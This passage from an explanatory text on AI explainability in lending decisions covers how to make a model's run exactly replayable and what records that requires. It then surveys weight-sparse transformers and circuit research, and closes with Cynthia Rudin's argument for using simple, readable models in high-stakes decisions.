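*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a more radical remedy, doing the model's calculations in whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result, and the model processes the same input identically on any machine with the same configuration.

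### What to keep for a replay

An operator who wants to replay Ben's decision months later has to plan for it on the day. Verma gives a long list of things to record, most of which fall under these headings:

- The exact weights, in the number format the server used. Companies often compress weights to save memory, and a compressed copy is a different model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that rounding weights to 4 bits changed the set of experts in 40% to 57% of the cases examined.
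- The full input, character for character. This includes the operator's hidden instructions and any earlier conversation, as well as what Ben typed.
- The retrieved documents. If the system looked up Ben's credit file or a web page, the operator needs the text as it was then, because a link may lead to something different by the time anyone checks.
- The temperature, the other sampling settings and the random seed.
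- The software, down to the version of each component. In Verma's tests, switching to another routine for calculating attention changed between 39% and 55% of the answers, depending on the model. Repeated runs with the same routine differed in fewer than 1% of cases.
- The hardware, including the type and number of chips and how the operator divided the model among them. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give for their system does not cover a change in any of these.

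Without a deterministic mode, the operator also needs to know how the server grouped the requests, what calculations it had stored and what else was in the batch. A bank might have to keep other customers' data just to replay Ben's refusal, which is a good reason for using the slower mode. Verma warns that even a complete list of these details doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

If an exact replay is impossible, someone with the weights can still do a weaker check by feeding the stored answer back into the model and looking at the score of each token, much as Ma and colleagues did. Because the text is fixed, one close choice between tokens can't change all the later words. At temperature zero, every stored token should have the highest score or one very close to it. A token with a very low score would suggest that somebody had altered the record or used a different model.

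### The same refusal, a thousand times

Suppose the lender has kept everything and can reproduce Ben's refusal exactly. It no longer needs to store a trace, since it can recalculate any intermediate number on demand. Recalculating the numbers for a 300-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take roughly four trillion multiplications. Ben would then know that the record is genuine, but not why he was refused or whether his year in the job affected the result.

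A replay does make experiments more reliable. The lender can change "one year in the job" to "two years", keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the answer changes, the edit must have caused it. On an ordinary server, heavy load might have caused the change instead. But this tests only one change to one application, so it still does not establish a sufficient reason.

Exact repetition can also hide how close a decision was. If an ordinary server refused Ben 990 times out of 1,000 and approved him ten times, he would have good grounds to ask for a human review. In a deterministic mode he would get 1,000 refusals, and the lender would have to look at the scores for "approve" and "refuse" to see they were almost equal.

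## A model trained so that its paths can be followed

An exact replay of a language model's run is as hard to read as the run itself. One suspected cause is the number of connections, since dense connections let a network spread one concept over many neurons and mix many concepts in one neuron. If they hide the path, removing most of them should reveal it. To test this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

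### Forcing weights to zero

The models are transformers trained to continue Python code. Training begins with an ordinary dense network. After every training step, the software keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training, which gives the model time to adapt. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

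A zero weight carries no signal, so each neuron reads from a few places and writes to a few. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training tends to represent each concept with only a few neurons.

Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They define a node as a single neuron or another individual number that a layer or attention head reads or writes, and an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes.

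To find the circuit for a task, the software gives each node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

$$\text{error on the task} + k \times \text{number of nodes left on},$$

where *k* sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed error, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

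The circuit has to pass two tests. It must still do the task when every other node is frozen, and performance should collapse when only the circuit's nodes are frozen and the rest of the model runs normally. Performance did collapse in the second test.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model reads an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, and has to choose between `")` and `')` at the end. Written as a program, with rounded values, its circuit looks like this:

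```
for every token so far:
    detector = 1 if the token is (" or (', otherwise 0
    type     = 1 if the token is (", -1 if it is (', otherwise 0
find the token where detector is highest, and copy its type
if the copied type is positive:   output ")
else:                             output ')
```

Two neurons near the start of the model calculate "detector" and "type". A later attention head uses the detector to score each earlier token, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quotation mark. The head copies the type from there, which raises the score of the matching ending.

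The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, so it is about as easy to read as the loan program. An attribution graph covers one prompt, but this circuit covers every prompt in the task, so someone who has followed the model through one string knows how it will close the next.

The circuit is connected to the rest of the model. Its main components have 41 connections, of which this task uses nine. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated code.

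A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the researchers used their account of it to predict an error. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did close long nested lists with one bracket too few, and so did dense models of similar ability. A wrong account would have been unlikely to predict such an odd failure.

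This second circuit is much less tidy. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Sixteen times smaller, and at least a hundred times dearer

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Since the two models were equally capable, this is good evidence that dense connections are part of what makes a model's decisions hard to trace.

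In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to label than those of an equally good dense model. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to come close to the model's own prediction, and the median was 12. These circuits leave out attention. When they trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

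According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so skipping a sparse model's zeros saves far less time than one might expect. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the parts of the chip that can handle scattered values.

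The other limit is size. For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for every token. The researchers expect that such models will probably never match the best dense ones.

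### Attention with less than 0.5% of its connections

A cheaper approach is to take a finished model and thin out only its attention. Ordinary attention heads copy at least a little from every earlier token, which makes it hard to say where information came from. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate between each pair of tokens. The gate between tokens *i* and *j* opens with probability

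$$\sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j),$$

where *q* and *k* are the lists of numbers that the head uses to compare tokens, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate lets nothing through. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates as far as it can while holding the model's average prediction error at a chosen target.

They did this with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo, which has 7 billion. Afterwards GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo 0.44%. The prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo, which means the probability the models gave the correct next token fell by roughly 2% and 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard tests. The losses are small, but the training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Tasks that depend on many distant parts of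 a long document might suffer more.

To measure the size of each circuit, the researchers ranked the attention heads by their effect on an answer and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with a name mentioned earlier, or with a number larger than an earlier one. OLMo was given a longer version of the name task and also had to fill in the name of an argument in a program's documentation. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. On a separate letter-copying task, the number of heads GPT-2 needed fell from 61 to nine.

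Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Researchers could identify the heads responsible for the links in a graph in minutes instead of hours. But the neurons are as dense as before, so researchers still need a stand-in to interpret them.

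### A circuit the model does not use

A small circuit can do a task in a different way from the model that contains it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with simple English sentences. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though on one of three tasks the difference was slight and some sparse models' circuits were no smaller.

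Drori then looked for a circuit that should not exist, because its task makes no sense. The task was to continue sentences such as "when Leo ran," with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about ten nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for the search, one name was always male and the other female, so choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender worked as well as choosing the one opposite to the second's. Only the first rule works when both names are male or both are female. The complete model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't be relying on the second rule, but many of the circuits got nearly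 all of them wrong. If a lender explained Ben's refusal with a circuit like this, the explanation could be short, readable and accurate on every case tested, and still describe a rule that the model does not follow.

Part of the reason is that freezing thousands of nodes changes how the remaining ones behave. Transformers rescale their internal values in every layer, so a weak signal can become strong once the others are gone. Drori also set the unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but concedes that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, might have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training, and they do not prove that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong.

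Even so, a sufficient reason has to pass a stricter test than freezing all the other nodes at their averages, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In early experiments they let the unused nodes take any value that occurs in the training data, and found this test much harder to pass. A reader of Drori's post suggests a compromise: switching off sets of other nodes chosen at random or to make the test hard.

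Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by examining one weight at a time. They delete a weight and note where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers test the rule on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that held up reliably. The share was 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Sparse training evidently makes individual weights easier to interpret, even without a search for circuits. But most of the sampled weights in the best model failed the test, and a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does.

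### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Other researchers have tried to get small circuits out of larger models without training them from scratch, but deleting weights may not be enough. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image-recognition model and retrained what was left. Recognising one kind of object involved an average of about 11,000 of the original model's 74,160 nodes, and slightly more in the thinned models. The thinned models' circuits contained fewer weights, but only because fewer weights remained in the whole model. The circuits may not have shrunk further because even the sparser model kept 10% of its weights, a hundred times the share kept in OpenAI's sparsest models.

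*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains a model to concentrate one behaviour in fewer connections. The method repeatedly cuts the least important connections and adjusts the model to reproduce its original outputs with the rest. It undoes any cut that harms the behaviour or the model's general ability too much. Across four behaviours and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those a leading search method found in the unchanged models.

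Small circuits allow checks that are impossible for big ones. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 possible subsets of edges, and a computer can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that for 11 of them, no smaller subset was enough. But the training method handles only one behaviour at a time, and it changes the model. If Ben's refusal came from the original model, a circuit in the retrained one is indirect evidence about his case.

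Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take an existing model and rewrite each of its weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones, *W* ≈ *AB*. Each unit between *A* and *B* then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They tested this on models with up to 27 billion parameters and found smaller circuits than rival methods did. In the largest model, though, they replaced only one matrix at a time, which makes one step of the path easier to read and leaves the others unchanged. They replaced every attention and neuron matrix only in GPT-2, and doing so required further training.

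The gains extend to larger models, but only for selected parts or behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main limitations of weight-sparse models.

Commenting on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which announced the OpenAI paper, Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training can't shorten a reason when the task itself makes it long. For example, a single neuron could take the majority vote on 101 questions, but the minimal reasons would be as long as before.

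### Rudin's case for small models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the difficulty by keeping opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. This is a fair criticism of approximate stand-ins, but it does not apply to sufficient reasons, which are exact.

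Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones, although many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. For example, a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently and can object to that.

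Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models to exist. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. McTavish and colleagues counted thousands of near-best decision trees for the COMPAS data, which is consistent with this argument.

COMPAS is right only about two times in three, so matching its accuracy is not a demanding test. A small gap in accuracy on one dataset also doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, so a lender would have to try both kinds of model on its own loans. Under Rudin's argument, the lender is responsible for making that comparison before choosing the model that nobody can read.

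Language is a harder case. "I paid late but never missed a payment" and "I never paid late but missed a payment" contain the same words, so a short list of rules that checks which words occur would treat the two sentences alike. No small readable model comes close to a modern language model at understanding or writing ordinary text. OpenAI's experiment gives an idea of what it takes to close that gap by making the language model itself readable.

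This reply does not refute Rudin's main claim, because the claim about accuracy concerns data that already come as meaningful items. Ben's application consists of four numbers, and a lender doesn't need a language model to compare them with a limit. If Ben also sends a letter, a language model could read it and enter "payments missed: 1" on a form, and the lender could then apply a short set of rules to reach a decision. Ben could check that entry against his letter without tracing anything inside the model. He could not check the model's output this way if the lender used the model to judge how convincing his excuse was.
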